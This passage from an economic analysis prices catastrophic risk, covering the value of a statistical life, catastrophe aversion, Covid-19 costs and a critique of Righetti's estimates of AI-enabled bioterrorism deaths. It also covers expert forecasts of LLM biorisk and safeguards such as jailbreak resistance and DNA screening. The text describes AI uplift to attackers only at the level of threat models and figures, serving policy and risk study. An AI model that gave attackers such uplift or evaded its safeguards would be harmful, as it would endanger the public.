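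With the cost counted in full, the baseline programme would not be worth starting. Spending the first year's GDP would buy a benefit worth 30% of a year's GDP. But the baseline also assumes that prevention is extremely expensive, and there is no evidence for that assumption either. Suppose that 1% of one year's GDP, around $280 billion, could remove a tenth of the removable risk. The benefit would then be 6% of a year's GDP, six times the cost. The case for a large budget therefore depends on how much risk the money would remove as well as on the high value of life.

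Jones has since taken leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic, a leading AI developer. Readers may want to know about this connection because Anthropic publicly argues for more attention to AI safety. A friend of his who writes the newsletter Platypus Economics discloses the move and notes that Jones's papers on AI risk predate it, so the job cannot have shaped them.

Jones models only extinction. Spending the same amount to prevent an event that kills fewer people is justified only if it reduces the event's probability by more. A 1% chance of an event that kills a tenth of the population adds as much to each person's risk of death as a 0.1% chance of extinction. Halving that 1% chance would be worth about 6% of a year's GDP, compared with 60% if the event were extinction. The $280 billion programme that achieved a tenth of that reduction would then return only $170 billion, and would not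 cover its cost unless the event were nearly twice as likely or the money nearly twice as effective.

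## Costs a catastrophe adds beyond the number of deaths

Multiplying expected deaths by the VSL gives a million deaths in one month the same cost as a million deaths spread over decades. Critics of this result often merge two claims. The first is that deaths are worse when they happen together, even if nothing else about them differs, a preference economists call catastrophe aversion. The second is that a catastrophe also harms survivors, who lose income, health and schooling. Survivors' losses are real and partly measurable, but most surveys find no catastrophe aversion.

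### Whether deaths count for more when they come together

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein imagined three environmental hazards. One has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million people, another has a 50% chance of killing 400, and the last is certain to kill 200. Each amounts to 200 expected deaths, or $2 billion at $10 million per death. Sunstein would deal with the one-in-a-million hazard first, because he thinks losing two-thirds of Americans would cost society far more than a million times as much as losing 200 people. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) uses his example to show that standard cost-benefit analysis treats the three hazards as equally bad.

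Some physicists calculated that the chance of a particle collider destroying the Earth was below 1 in 50 million over ten years, and called the experiment safe. With 6 billion people then alive, that limit still allows 120 expected deaths. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2003) argued that a risk of that size would be at least as bad as the certain death of 120 people, because society is averse to risk and N deaths are at least N times as bad for it as one. Risk aversion also explains why people buy insurance even though insurers expect to profit from it.

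People insure their houses because each dollar matters more to someone who has lost most of their money. The comparison with insurance holds for lives only if the millionth death does more harm than the first, which Kent treats as a principle without showing that it is true. It is plausible if so many deaths would bring down hospitals, food supplies or the government, but that extra harm falls on survivors, and an analyst can count it directly.

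Dread is another reason to pay more to prevent deaths. In *Valuing the Risk of Death from Terrorist Attacks*, Robinson, Hammitt and colleagues (2010) suggest that the VSL for terrorism might be twice the usual figure, because people may find terrorism more frightening and less controllable than workplace accidents. Hammitt later described AI in similar terms, calling it "obviously not understood and not under our perceived control" in an interview for Broad and Metz's *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process that?* (2026). A dread premium depends on how people die, not how many die, so it would apply to a terrorist attack with one victim but not to a year with unusually many road deaths.

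Catastrophe aversion also conflicts with fairness, as the decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed in 1980. Keller and Sarin later asked 53 people how to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. Equal doses would leave everyone with a 10% risk of death. Giving all the serum to half the islanders would leave those 50 with a 5% risk and the other 50 with a 15% risk. The expected toll is ten deaths under both plans, but equal doses make a very high toll slightly more likely, so a catastrophe-averse official should choose the unequal plan. All but one of the 53 chose equal doses. Keeney's proof assumes that each person's risk is independent of everyone else's, which is not true in a pandemic, so the conflict may be weaker there.

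Grief can be a reason to prefer that deaths happen together. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a family of four who must fly and can choose among four aircraft, one of which is defective. Each person's risk is the same whether they fly together or separately, but if they all take the same plane, hardly anyone in the family can be left to mourn the others. In larger disasters too, the number of mourners per death falls as more people die together. If everyone has 20 close friends and relatives and the victims are random, each victim leaves 18 mourners on average when the event kills a tenth of humanity, two when it kills nine-tenths, and none when it kills everyone.

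### What people choose in surveys

Rheinberger and Treich tabulate 19 survey results on risks to life. Thirteen show a preference for the more catastrophic option, three show catastrophe aversion and three are mixed. In one of the studies, Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people about safety on the London Underground. 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents. Rheinberger and Treich report that 67% thought the separate accidents worse, but some of those who disagreed with the statement may have thought the two equally bad. When asked how to spend a safety budget, 23% wanted to use it to prevent large accidents.

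The psychologists Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found the same preference among several hundred students. More than 70% would rather reduce the number of accidents with one death than the number with 300 deaths, even though reducing the large accidents would have lowered expected deaths by 10%. The psychologists also rejected any formula based only on the death toll. They thought an accident's social cost depends heavily on what it signals about future accidents, so a small accident that reveals an unknown danger can matter more than a large one that doesn't.

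Rheinberger estimated the strength of the preference in his own survey, which asked people to choose between road safety policies that differed in the number of accidents and the deaths in each. He then fitted a formula in which N deaths in one accident count as N^γ. A γ of 1 gives the ordinary VSL method, and a higher γ means catastrophe aversion. His estimate was 0.84, which means that each death counted for less in a large accident than in a small one. Some respondents explained that they held the authorities responsible for frequent small accidents but saw rare large ones as bad luck.

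Small differences in γ have an enormous effect on the value of each death in a global catastrophe. If a single death is valued at $10 million, the value per death in larger events is as follows.

| γ | Each of 100 deaths | Each of 830 million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.84 (Rheinberger's estimate) | $4.8 million | $370,000 |
| 1 (ordinary VSL) | $10 million | $10 million |
| 1.1 | $16 million | $78 million |
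| 1.2 | $25 million | $610 million |

Researchers could hardly tell from a survey about accidents with a handful of deaths whether γ, the exponent on the number of deaths, is 1 or 1.1. Yet using 1.1 instead of 1 makes preventing a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity eight times as valuable.

Most of the surveys involve fewer than 1,000 deaths, and their results depend on wording. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people chose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One would save 200 people, while the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The certain outcome was chosen by 72% of people when the question described lives saved, but by only 22% when it described the same outcomes as deaths. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues also found that people were less sensitive to the number of lives saved when more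 lives were at risk. This looks more like a failure to grasp large tolls than a considered view about the value of life.

One of the three studies that found catastrophe aversion, by Itaoka and colleagues, asked about nuclear accidents that would kill thousands of people. Respondents focused more on the size of the accident than on its probability. Nuclear accidents are closer to the AI case than the train and road accidents in other surveys because, like an AI-enabled pandemic, they are unfamiliar and beyond the control of the people at risk. The study's finding is a reason to test a catastrophe premium in a sensitivity analysis, but one study is not enough to justify including the premium in the main estimate.

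Whether deaths from terrorism carry a premium depends on which deaths they are compared with. In a national survey by Viscusi, Americans valued preventing a death from terrorism almost twice as much as preventing one from a natural disaster, but about the same as preventing one from a traffic accident, according to Vanderbilt Law School. The gap between terrorism and natural disasters came partly from dread of terrorism and partly from a belief that some disaster victims had chosen to live with the risk. Official values are based on deaths similar to traffic deaths, so the survey is not a reason to raise the VSL for terrorism. It also suggests that people might pay less to prevent a natural pandemic than a deliberate one with the same death toll.

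### How governments treat large accidents

Standard cost-benefit analysis adds no premium when many people die in the same event. The higher British and provisional American values for cancer deaths, described earlier, reflect the type of death and apply even when only one person dies. An official who doubled the VSL to $20 million for an engineered pandemic on the same grounds would apply that value to each death whether the pandemic killed ten people or a billion.

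Several European countries treat large accidents more strictly, but outside the calculation of benefits. Their regulators set a maximum frequency for accidents at each death toll. Under a proportional limit, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, while under a catastrophe-averse limit it must be rarer still, such as 100 times. Regulators first reject any option that breaks the limit, then compare the costs and benefits of the rest. Rheinberger and Treich object that such limits have little theoretical basis.

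Kent proposed a limit of this kind for the destruction of humanity. Under British radiation rules at the time, the risk of killing about five people could not exceed one in a million per year. Scaling that limit to 6 billion deaths gives roughly one in a million billion per year, even without any extra weight for large tolls. No government could show that advanced AI meets such a standard. Kent concedes that comparing the risk with an activity's benefits might justify a looser limit, and cost-benefit analysis is meant to make that comparison.

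Without an official premium for catastrophes, analysts have had to choose their own figures. According to Rheinberger and Treich, Richard Posner valued each life at $50,000 when he considered a particle accelerator, but used $28 million to price human extinction in 2100. He wanted the higher figure, which is 560 times the lower one, to reflect the horror of extinction. No survey could establish which figure is right.

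### What Covid-19 cost the people who survived

Cutler and Summers (2020), in *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus*, estimated the total US loss from the pandemic at about $16 trillion, or 90% of a year's GDP. Deaths accounted for only 27% of that loss. The last column of the table below divides each loss by the 625,000 deaths they projected.

| Loss | Basis of the estimate | Total | Per death |
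|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Official forecasts for 2020–2030 from before and after the outbreak | $7.6 trillion | $12.1 million |
| Deaths | 625,000 at a VSL of $7 million | $4.4 trillion | $7.0 million |
| Lasting illness | About a third of 3.2 million survivors of severe disease, each losing 35% of the value of a life | $2.6 trillion | $4.1 million |
| Anxiety and depression | 79 million more adults with symptoms for a year, at $20,000 each | $1.6 trillion | $2.5 million |
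| All losses | | $16.1 trillion | $25.8 million |

The full cost per death is therefore nearly four times the VSL that Cutler and Summers used. With a VSL of $10 million, which would also raise the cost assigned to lasting illness, the full cost per death would be about $31 million.

Counting survivors' losses also raises the estimated return on prevention. In an example from Cutler and Summers, $6 million of testing, followed by contact tracing and isolation, prevents 14 deaths worth $96 million and 33 severe cases worth $80 million. Leaving out the illnesses would reduce the benefit by almost half.

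These were forecasts from October 2020, and some were wrong. The Institute for Progress repeated the exercise 18 months later in *Weighing the Cost of the Pandemic* (2022). Its total was again about $16 trillion, within a range of $10 trillion to $22 trillion, but the match was partly a coincidence. It estimated lost output at only $1.3 trillion to $2.4 trillion, because the economy had recovered faster than forecasters expected. But it used a higher death count, between 1.1 million and 1.4 million, and added $0.8 trillion to $1.7 trillion for the later effects of four to eight months of lost learning, which Cutler and Summers had left out.

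On these later figures, survivors' losses are roughly $6 million to $11 million per death, compared with nearly $19 million in the earlier estimate. Adding them to a VSL of $10 million gives a full cost of $16 million to $21 million per death. Even this may be too high, because the Institute for Progress assumes that a person with anxiety, depression and an eating disorder suffers three times the loss of a person with only one of them. These disorders are the largest item, at $2.3 trillion to $6.3 trillion.

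The American figures are also a poor guide to the rest of the world. *Global investments in pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* cites more than 18 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, and a 3.3% fall in global GDP in 2020. World output was about $85 trillion, so the fall was worth $2.8 trillion, or around $160,000 for each death over the two years. The true loss was larger, because the economy would otherwise have grown and the damage lasted beyond 2020, but still far below $12 million per death. Poorer countries had less income to lose, and they also suffered harms that GDP does not measure. *Outlook of pandemic preparedness in a post-COVID-19 world* reports that disruptions to routine vaccination affected more than 80 million children. Any who die as a result belong in the death toll, so including them in the survivors' losses as well would count them twice.

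### Where the same loss can enter twice

The VSL already includes the consumption people would lose by dying, because they pay for safety partly so that they can go on earning and spending. A fall in GDP includes the output of the people who died, so adding the whole fall to the VSL counts part of that output twice.

For Covid-19, the overlap between lost GDP and the value placed on the deaths is small. In the American data in Cutler and Summers's appendix, 79% of those who had died were 65 or older, so their projection implies about 130,000 deaths among younger people. Even if each of them would have produced $150,000 a year for ten years, their lost output would total about $200 billion, less than 3% of the $7.6 trillion in lost GDP. But if a catastrophe killed a tenth of the workforce, much of the fall in GDP would be the lost output of the dead. Counting only the income that survivors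 lose avoids including that output twice. British analysts need to be especially careful, because their official value of preventing a death already includes lost output.

An analyst who doubles the VSL because people dread engineered pandemics, and then adds the cost of anxiety among survivors, may be counting the same fear twice. A premium on large death tolls that is meant to represent social collapse may also cause double counting if the analysis separately includes the income lost in the collapse.

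The United States set aside $4.6 trillion for COVID-19 relief, but most of that money moved from taxpayers to other people and was not a loss to the country as a whole. The Institute for Progress therefore counts only the $0.5 trillion the government spent on goods and services, plus an estimated $0.5 trillion to $1.4 trillion of economic damage from the taxes that fund the relief.

Even when each loss is counted only once, the cost per death depends partly on the response to the disease. Some of the lost output came from distancing measures that prevented deaths. Successful distancing reduces the number of deaths and may increase the economic loss, and both changes raise the cost per death. A figure of $26 million per death therefore reflects one disease and the response to it, so it isn't a general price for pandemic deaths.

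### Why the extra cost per death shrinks in larger events

The larger the share of people a catastrophe kills, the fewer survivors there are to bear further losses, and the more deaths there are to divide those losses among. If V is the VSL, φ the share of people killed and L the average loss to each survivor,

cost per death = V + L × (1 − φ) / φ

Cutler and Summers' estimate implies a loss of about $36,000 for each surviving American. The other values of L in the table are assumptions, and they rise with the death toll because a deadlier event would probably damage the economy more.

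| Share of people killed | Loss per survivor | Extra cost per death |
|---|---|---|
| 0.19% (Cutler and Summers' Covid-19 projection) | $36,000 | $19 million |
| 1% | $100,000 | $9.9 million |
| 10% | $200,000 | $1.8 million |
| 50% | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| 100% | no survivors | none |

If an event kills a tenth of the population, there are nine survivors for each death. A loss of $200,000 per survivor, which is more than two years of American output per person, would then add only 18% to a VSL of $10 million. To double the cost per death, each survivor would have to lose about $1.1 million. Applying the $19 million per death from Covid-19 to 33 million American deaths would put survivors' losses at more than $600 trillion, or about 20 years of national output.

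Counting survivors' losses raises the cost per death only for sub-extinction events, and mainly for the smaller ones. A sub-extinction event costs more in total than extinction only if the average survivor's loss exceeds the value of a life. For example, if a life is valued at $10 million and an event kills 90% of humanity and costs each survivor $1 million, the average loss across everyone alive beforehand is $9.1 million, compared with $10 million for extinction.

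Kent asks whether it would be far worse for everyone to die than for almost everyone to die. He observes that answering yes suggests placing a high value on future lives, since the number of immediate deaths is nearly the same. If only people alive today count, extinction is worse only because the few who would have survived also die, and this difference is partly offset because they are spared the losses they would have suffered as survivors.

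### Old victims and young victims

Under a single VSL, the deaths of a 20-year-old and an 85-year-old count as equal losses. The alternative is to value the life-years each victim loses. By the HHS method, a VSL of $10 million implies about $433,000 per life-year at a 3% discount rate. Multiplying that figure by the discounted years left at other ages, with rounded life expectancies, gives the following values.

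| Age at death | Years left | Fixed VSL | Value of the life-years lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | $10 million | $12.0 million |
| 40 | 40.7 | $10 million | $10.0 million |
| 75 | 12 | $10 million | $4.3 million |
| 85 | 6 | $10 million | $2.3 million |

The life-year method cuts the value of an old person's death by more than half but, because of discounting, raises that of a young person's death by only about a fifth.

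The method makes a large difference for Covid-19, which killed mostly older people. The Institute for Progress valued each year in good health at about $500,000. It assumed that victims would otherwise have lived another 10 to 14.4 years on average, not all of those years in good health, which gave about $3.0 million to $4.6 million per death. *Assessing the impact of one million COVID-19 deaths in America* (Silva, Goosby and Reid, 2023) instead combined changes in national income with the value of lives lost, and arrived at $3.57 trillion for a million deaths, or about $3.6 million each.

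The life-year method also has a moral drawback: it gives less protection to old people and, if the analyst also adjusts for quality of life, to people who are already ill. The Institute for Progress makes this adjustment in its lower estimate, which assumes that victims were less healthy than others their age. The public outcry over EPA's "senior discount" suggests that many Americans reject ranking lives this way. On the other hand, a fixed VSL counts a disease like the 1918 influenza, which killed unusually many young adults, as no worse than one that kills the same number of people in their eighties.

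The age of the victims matters less when an event kills people of all ages at random. The average American is about 40, so a fixed value per death (the VSL) and a value per life-year give similar totals. A power failure would probably kill frail people first, but nobody knows which age groups an engineered pathogen would hit hardest. The Institute for Progress chose life-years for Covid-19 but considers the VSL appropriate when nobody knows who will die. This supports using a fixed $10 million per death for a pandemic that has not happened yet, with life-years as a check. Measured in life-years, the benefit of prevention would fall by 57% if every victim were about 75 and rise by 20% if every victim were about 20.

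## Engineered pandemics made easier by AI: from capability to expected deaths to dollars

AI developers test whether their models can help people with dangerous biology, but officials need an estimate of deaths, not a test score, to apply the VSL. Righetti (2025) makes such an estimate in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report written at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. He estimates that if an AI system passed two thresholds of biological capability and nobody took countermeasures, the chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic would rise from 0.15% a year to about 1%. He equates this increase with 12,000 additional expected deaths, or about $100 billion, every year.

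The $100 billion figure is probably several times too low for the scenario it describes, because Righetti's death tolls are medians and cost-benefit analysis requires means. But it also needs a downward correction, because the scenario assumes that AI greatly improves beginners' results in the laboratory. The largest published trial of that assumption used models from mid-2025 and found no clear improvement.

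### From a test result to an epidemic

Righetti's estimate covers only part of the biological risk from AI, the risk that individuals or very small groups deliberately engineer a virus that could cause an epidemic. He leaves out states, laboratory accidents and agents that do not spread from person to person. He chose individuals and very small groups because trained specialists and better-resourced groups may already be capable of an attack, so AI would change their chances less.

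The first threshold is met if a randomised trial finds that access to AI raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus in the laboratory within three months by at least ten percentage points, for example from 1% to 11%. The second is met if expert judges rate the attack plans such graduates write with AI help as satisfactory. Both measure uplift, which is how much AI help increases a person's chance of succeeding at a harmful task.

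Six parameters connect these results to deaths:

deaths per year = people with the necessary means × share able to do the laboratory work × share who would not be stopped × share who would try in a given year × chance that an attack becomes an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

Righetti counts an outbreak as an epidemic if it kills at least 10,000 people. He estimates most of the parameters separately for specialists, other science graduates and everyone else. The totals are as follows.

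| Quantity | Today | With both thresholds crossed |
|---|---|---|
| People with the necessary means | about 220 million | about 220 million |
| Those who could carry out an attack | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Chance of an attack in a given year | a little under 1% | about 5% |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of an epidemic in a given year | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| Deaths per epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |
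| Headline deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, because Righetti thinks the newly capable people are less likely than the specialists to attempt an attack. He also assumes that more people would try if the task were easier, so he doubles the share of non-specialists who would do so. Without that doubling, his central values give a chance of about 0.7% a year, so this assumption accounts for nearly half of the increase. No laboratory trial can test it, and Righetti lists willingness to attack among the parameters with the weakest evidence.

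The two changes also reinforce each other. Deaths stay below 10,000 a year when Righetti raises only the laboratory success of science graduates, to 10%, and below 33,000 when he raises only their willingness, to one in a million per year. Deaths exceed 100,000 when he raises both. A developer who measures only laboratory uplift could therefore miss much of the danger, or could exaggerate it if hardly anyone wants to cause an epidemic.

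### How far the reviewers disagreed

Righetti asked six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) to read a draft and make their own estimates. The brackets show 90% intervals, and each number for the reviewers is the group's median answer.

| Estimate by | Chance of an epidemic: today → thresholds crossed | Deaths per year: today → thresholds crossed |
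|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) → 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) | 2,000 (146–35,000) → 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| All eleven reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) → 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) | 2,000 (100–68,000) → 8,000 (550–250,000) |
| The six experts | 0.2% (0.01–1%) → 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) | 5,000 (58–237,000) → 7,000 (500–550,000) |

At Righetti's price per death, the reviewers' increase of 6,000 deaths comes to about $53 billion a year and the experts' increase of 2,000 to about $18 billion. The experts' figures are odd, since the chance of an epidemic triples while deaths rise by only 40%. This can happen because each figure is a separate median, and the expert in the middle on one question may not be in the middle on another. That also makes subtracting one group median from another a poor way to measure how much risk AI adds.

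The agreement between Righetti and his reviewers is weak evidence that he is right, because they had seen his reasoning and numbers, which tends to pull estimates together. Even so, some individuals gave 90% intervals that did not overlap. One reviewer did not expect AI to solve a lone attacker's technical problems, while another expected AI to have a stronger effect than most people think. Several doubted that anyone could usefully estimate the chance of evading the authorities separately from the chance of laboratory success.

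The result also differs between versions, so anyone quoting it has to choose one. In the web summary of GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, the annual chance rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, with about 10,000 expected deaths a year and $120 billion in damages. Those probabilities match the reviewers' medians in the full report, but the damages come to $12 million per death, well above the value Righetti uses there.

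### Why 14,000 is not the expected number of deaths

Multiplying the 1.05% chance by 2.5 million deaths gives about 26,000 deaths a year, nearly twice the headline figure of 14,000. For today's risk, the same multiplication gives 3,750 instead of 2,000. The figures differ because Righetti ran a simulation instead of multiplying the central values. The simulation draws each parameter at random from its range 100,000 times and calculates the deaths per year for each draw. The 14,000 is the median of the results. Righetti labels it the 50th percentile in his charts, but in the abstract he describes the increase as "additional expected deaths".

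The 26,000 combines a probability close to the median with a death toll close to the mean, so it is not the mean either. Righetti's 90% range for the toll of one epidemic runs from 100,000 to 10 million. If the toll is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, that range implies a median of 1 million and a mean of about 2.7 million, which is close to his figure of 2.5 million.

Cost-benefit analysis needs the mean throughout, because the median ignores how bad the worse half of the outcomes is. In most years no lone attacker will cause an epidemic, so the median number of deaths in a year is zero, whether the rare epidemic would kill ten thousand people or a billion. A government comparing many programmes also has to add estimates for different threats. It can do this with means, because the expected deaths from two threats equal the sum of the expected deaths from each,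 which is not always true of medians.

To show his reviewers why tails matter, Righetti gave the example of an epidemic with a 50% chance of killing 10,000 people, a 40% chance of killing 100,000 and a 10% chance of killing 10 million. The mean is 1.045 million deaths, and the worst outcome accounts for 96% of it. (Righetti puts the mean at 1.4 million and the worst outcome's share at two-thirds, but those figures don't follow from his own numbers.) A typical outcome is less than a tenth of the mean, so an official who priced only that outcome would miss nearly all of the expected loss.

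The published intervals allow a rough estimate of the mean number of deaths per year. For a lognormal distribution,

mean = median × exp(σ²/2), where σ = ln(95th percentile / 5th percentile) / 3.29

With the thresholds crossed, σ is ln(305,000 / 1,200) / 3.29, or 1.68. The mean is then about four times the median, or 58,000 deaths a year. For today's risk, the method gives a mean of about 8,000. The increase is about 50,000 expected deaths a year, or $500 billion at $10 million per death. Applying the formula to the probability alone gives a mean chance of 2.6% a year. Multiplying this by 2.5 million deaths gives 65,000, reasonably close to 58,000.

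These means are more relevant than the medians but less reliable, because they depend heavily on the few draws above the 95th percentile, in which several pessimistic guesses coincide. An analyst who thinks Righetti's upper limits are too high should lower them and recalculate the mean, since switching to the median would hide the disagreement.

### The few epidemics that dominate the average

No terrorist has yet caused an epidemic, so Righetti estimates the size of one from natural epidemics. Marani and colleagues (2021) examined epidemics since 1600, and their results imply that an epidemic kills an average of 2.2 million people per year while it lasts. Glennerster and colleagues (2023) adjusted that work by using only modern data and removing the possibility of more than a billion deaths, among other changes, and got 1.5 million. Epidemics in both studies last one to three years, so Righetti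 doubles these annual figures to get a total for each event. Fan and colleagues (2016) looked at twentieth-century influenza pandemics, which imply about 20 million deaths per event.

Without the influenza study, most of the averages Righetti compares lie between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. When he excludes epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the range falls to 0.4 million to 1.1 million. Well over half of the average therefore comes from epidemics deadlier than any since at least the 1918 influenza.

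Marani and colleagues found that epidemic sizes follow a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an epidemic kills more than x people is

P(deaths > x) = (m / x)^α

where m is the smallest epidemic counted and α measures how quickly large epidemics become rare. This is a heavy-tailed distribution, one in which rare, very large events contribute much of the average. When α is 1 or less, the average has no limit unless the analyst sets a maximum size. Suppose, for illustration, that α is 0.5 and m is 10,000 deaths, so that an epidemic 100 times larger is ten times rarer. The average is then the square root of m times the maximum:

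| Largest epidemic allowed | Average deaths per epidemic |
|---|---|
| 100 million deaths | 1 million |
| 1 billion deaths | 3.2 million |
| 8.3 billion deaths (everyone alive today) | 9.1 million |

If an epidemic can kill at most a billion people, fewer than 1% of epidemics kill more than 100 million, but those account for about two-thirds of deaths. Four centuries of records contain very few epidemics of that size, so the average death toll depends mostly on the events with the least evidence.

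For Righetti's scenario, the choice changes the value of prevention by a factor of ten or more. The table uses his increase of 0.9 percentage points in the annual chance of an epidemic without adjustment and varies only the average death toll.

| Average deaths per epidemic | Basis | Extra deaths per year | Value at $10 million per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | low end, without events above 100 million deaths | 3,600 | $36 billion |
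| 1.1 million | high end, without those events | 9,900 | $99 billion |
| 2.5 million | Righetti's estimate | 22,500 | $225 billion |
| 4.5 million | high end, with those events | 40,500 | $405 billion |
| 20 million | twentieth-century influenza | 180,000 | $1.8 trillion |

Even the lowest row may be too high. Righetti's model uses 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, but in an appendix he cites an average of about 300,000, about an eighth as many, from the work of Marani and colleagues.

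Natural epidemics may also be a poor guide to deliberate ones. An attacker might choose the pathogen that is easiest to make, even if it isn't especially deadly, but is unlikely to aim for a mild outbreak. Righetti reports that forecasters, and subject experts in particular, consider human-caused epidemics that kill more than 100 million people far less likely than the historical pattern suggests. He takes this as a sign that such a virus may be very hard to design.

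If his range is read as lognormal, only about 1 in 2,000 of his epidemics would kill more than 100 million people, compared with about 1 in 100 in the Pareto illustration. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be eight times larger still, so it adds almost nothing to his $100 billion figure. That figure covers epidemics up to roughly the size of Covid-19, and an analyst worried about larger ones would have to add them separately.

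In Righetti's second scenario, AI or some other technology also helps people find viruses that could cause a pandemic. He raises the annual chance of an epidemic from 1.05% to 1.3% and the average toll from 2.5 million to 10 million deaths, with an upper limit of 100 million. The headline figure becomes 52,000 deaths a year, and he values the increase over today's risk at about $440 billion. These figures are also medians. The six experts were more pessimistic than he was here, with a median of 68,000 deaths a year.

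### An American price for deaths worldwide

The $100 billion covers only deaths. Righetti multiplies 12,000 deaths by $8.75 million, a VSL he takes from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency and adjusts for inflation. He applies it to victims everywhere, though he says lower values would be defensible for the whole world and lists several. The table also includes the $10 million VSL used elsewhere in this analysis, and its last column uses the rough estimate of the mean.

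| Value per death | Basis | 12,000 deaths (Righetti's medians) | 50,000 deaths (estimated means) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | round American value | $120 billion | $500 billion |
| $8.75 million | Righetti's choice | $105 billion | $438 billion |
| $3 million | $100,000 for each of 30 years of life lost | $36 billion | $150 billion |
| $1.5 million | four times average world consumption for each year lost | $18 billion | $75 billion |
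| $1.3 million | VSL scaled to each country's income | $16 billion | $65 billion |

Righetti seems to have changed his mind about the dollar value of a death while writing. The heading above his discussion still has $3 million, and he marks that value as preferred in his list. He also gives the cost of a 2.5-million-death epidemic as $9 trillion in one place and $23 trillion in another. The lower total fits $3 million per death plus economic losses, and the higher one fits $8.75 million per death plus the same losses.

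Those economic losses are $0.57 million per death. Righetti derives them from an equation by Glennerster and colleagues, in which a pandemic that kills one person in a thousand costs 2.1% of world output a year. He assumes the pandemic lasts two years. For 12,000 deaths, this adds about $7 billion, or 6% of the combined total. The loss per death is far smaller than the American figure for Covid-19, partly because it covers the whole world. It also leaves out lasting illness and lost schooling. At the lowest VSL in the table, economic losses would make up 30% of the total, so they matter much more to an analyst who prices deaths by local income.

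A US agency that counted only American deaths would include about 500 of the 12,000, if the epidemic killed the same share of people in every country. Preventing the American deaths would be worth $4.4 billion at Righetti's price, or about $18 billion with the estimated means.

Righetti also uses the $100 billion to argue that the scenario meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. His case has to rest on the number of deaths, because deaths priced with a VSL are not economic damage, and on his figures the economic part is only $7 billion.

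### A larger survey, and what safeguards might change

According to an article republished by Wish Pittsburgh, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters between December 2024 and February 2025 to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The question covered laboratory accidents and attacks by groups or states, which Righetti leaves out, but excluded the smaller epidemics that he counts.

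In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on a written test about solving laboratory problems. Superforecasters gave similar answers. If each such epidemic killed just over 100,000 people, the increase of 1.2 percentage points would mean 1,200 more expected deaths a year, or $12 billion at $10 million per death. With Righetti's figure of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, it would mean 30,000 more expected deaths a year, or $300 billion.

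The survey and Righetti's model give similar probabilities, but they are not fully independent because Righetti used answers from the survey to set several of his parameters. He says, however, that he had not seen the survey's overall result when he estimated today's risk at 0.15%.

AI passed the test almost at once. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the paper on the survey, reports that large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, have already matched a top team of virologists. The median respondent had not expected this until after 2030. Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that the risk for 2028 is now 1.5%. Yet the institute surveyed 77 forecasters some months after AI had passed the test, and their median was again 0.3%, even though the new question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage. The two surveys had different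 groups of respondents, and developers had added safeguards in the meantime. Still, the experts in the first survey probably overestimated how much a written test reveals about real attacks.

Experts also put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched virologists on the written test, but only 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a virus. The second scenario is far more dangerous, so coherent forecasts would be higher for it. Differences of a few tenths of a percentage point between scenarios therefore mean little.

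The effect of safeguards is large enough to matter despite that objection. The institute started from the scenario in which half of non-experts can make a virus, then asked what would happen if two measures were combined. Developers would keep their most advanced models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules). Major economies would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen both customers and orders. The median expert's estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4%, close to the level without AI uplift.

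That cut of 0.85 points would prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year, worth $8.5 billion. If each epidemic killed 2.5 million people, it would prevent about 21,000 expected deaths a year, worth more than $210 billion. These are benefits to the whole world in a year when AI is already highly capable, so they don't measure the value of safeguards on today's models. The 0.4% depends on both measures, so it doesn't show how much of the cut is due to AI developers and how much to DNA screening.

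The survey asked experts to imagine that the most advanced models were closed, an assumption that looks weak in 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that anyone can adapt an open model in private, beyond the reach of regulators. It adds that the leading developers' models are still more likely to have the computing power to create something new. If open models lag behind by a year or two, closing the leading ones delays the danger for about that long, after which prevention depends more on DNA screening.

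### When beginners tried the laboratory work

Righetti's scenario begins with a hypothetical trial result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trial that he later helped to run, as one of the paper's senior authors. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet without AI or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' biology safety filters switched off. For eight weeks, participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus, using a harmless stand-in.

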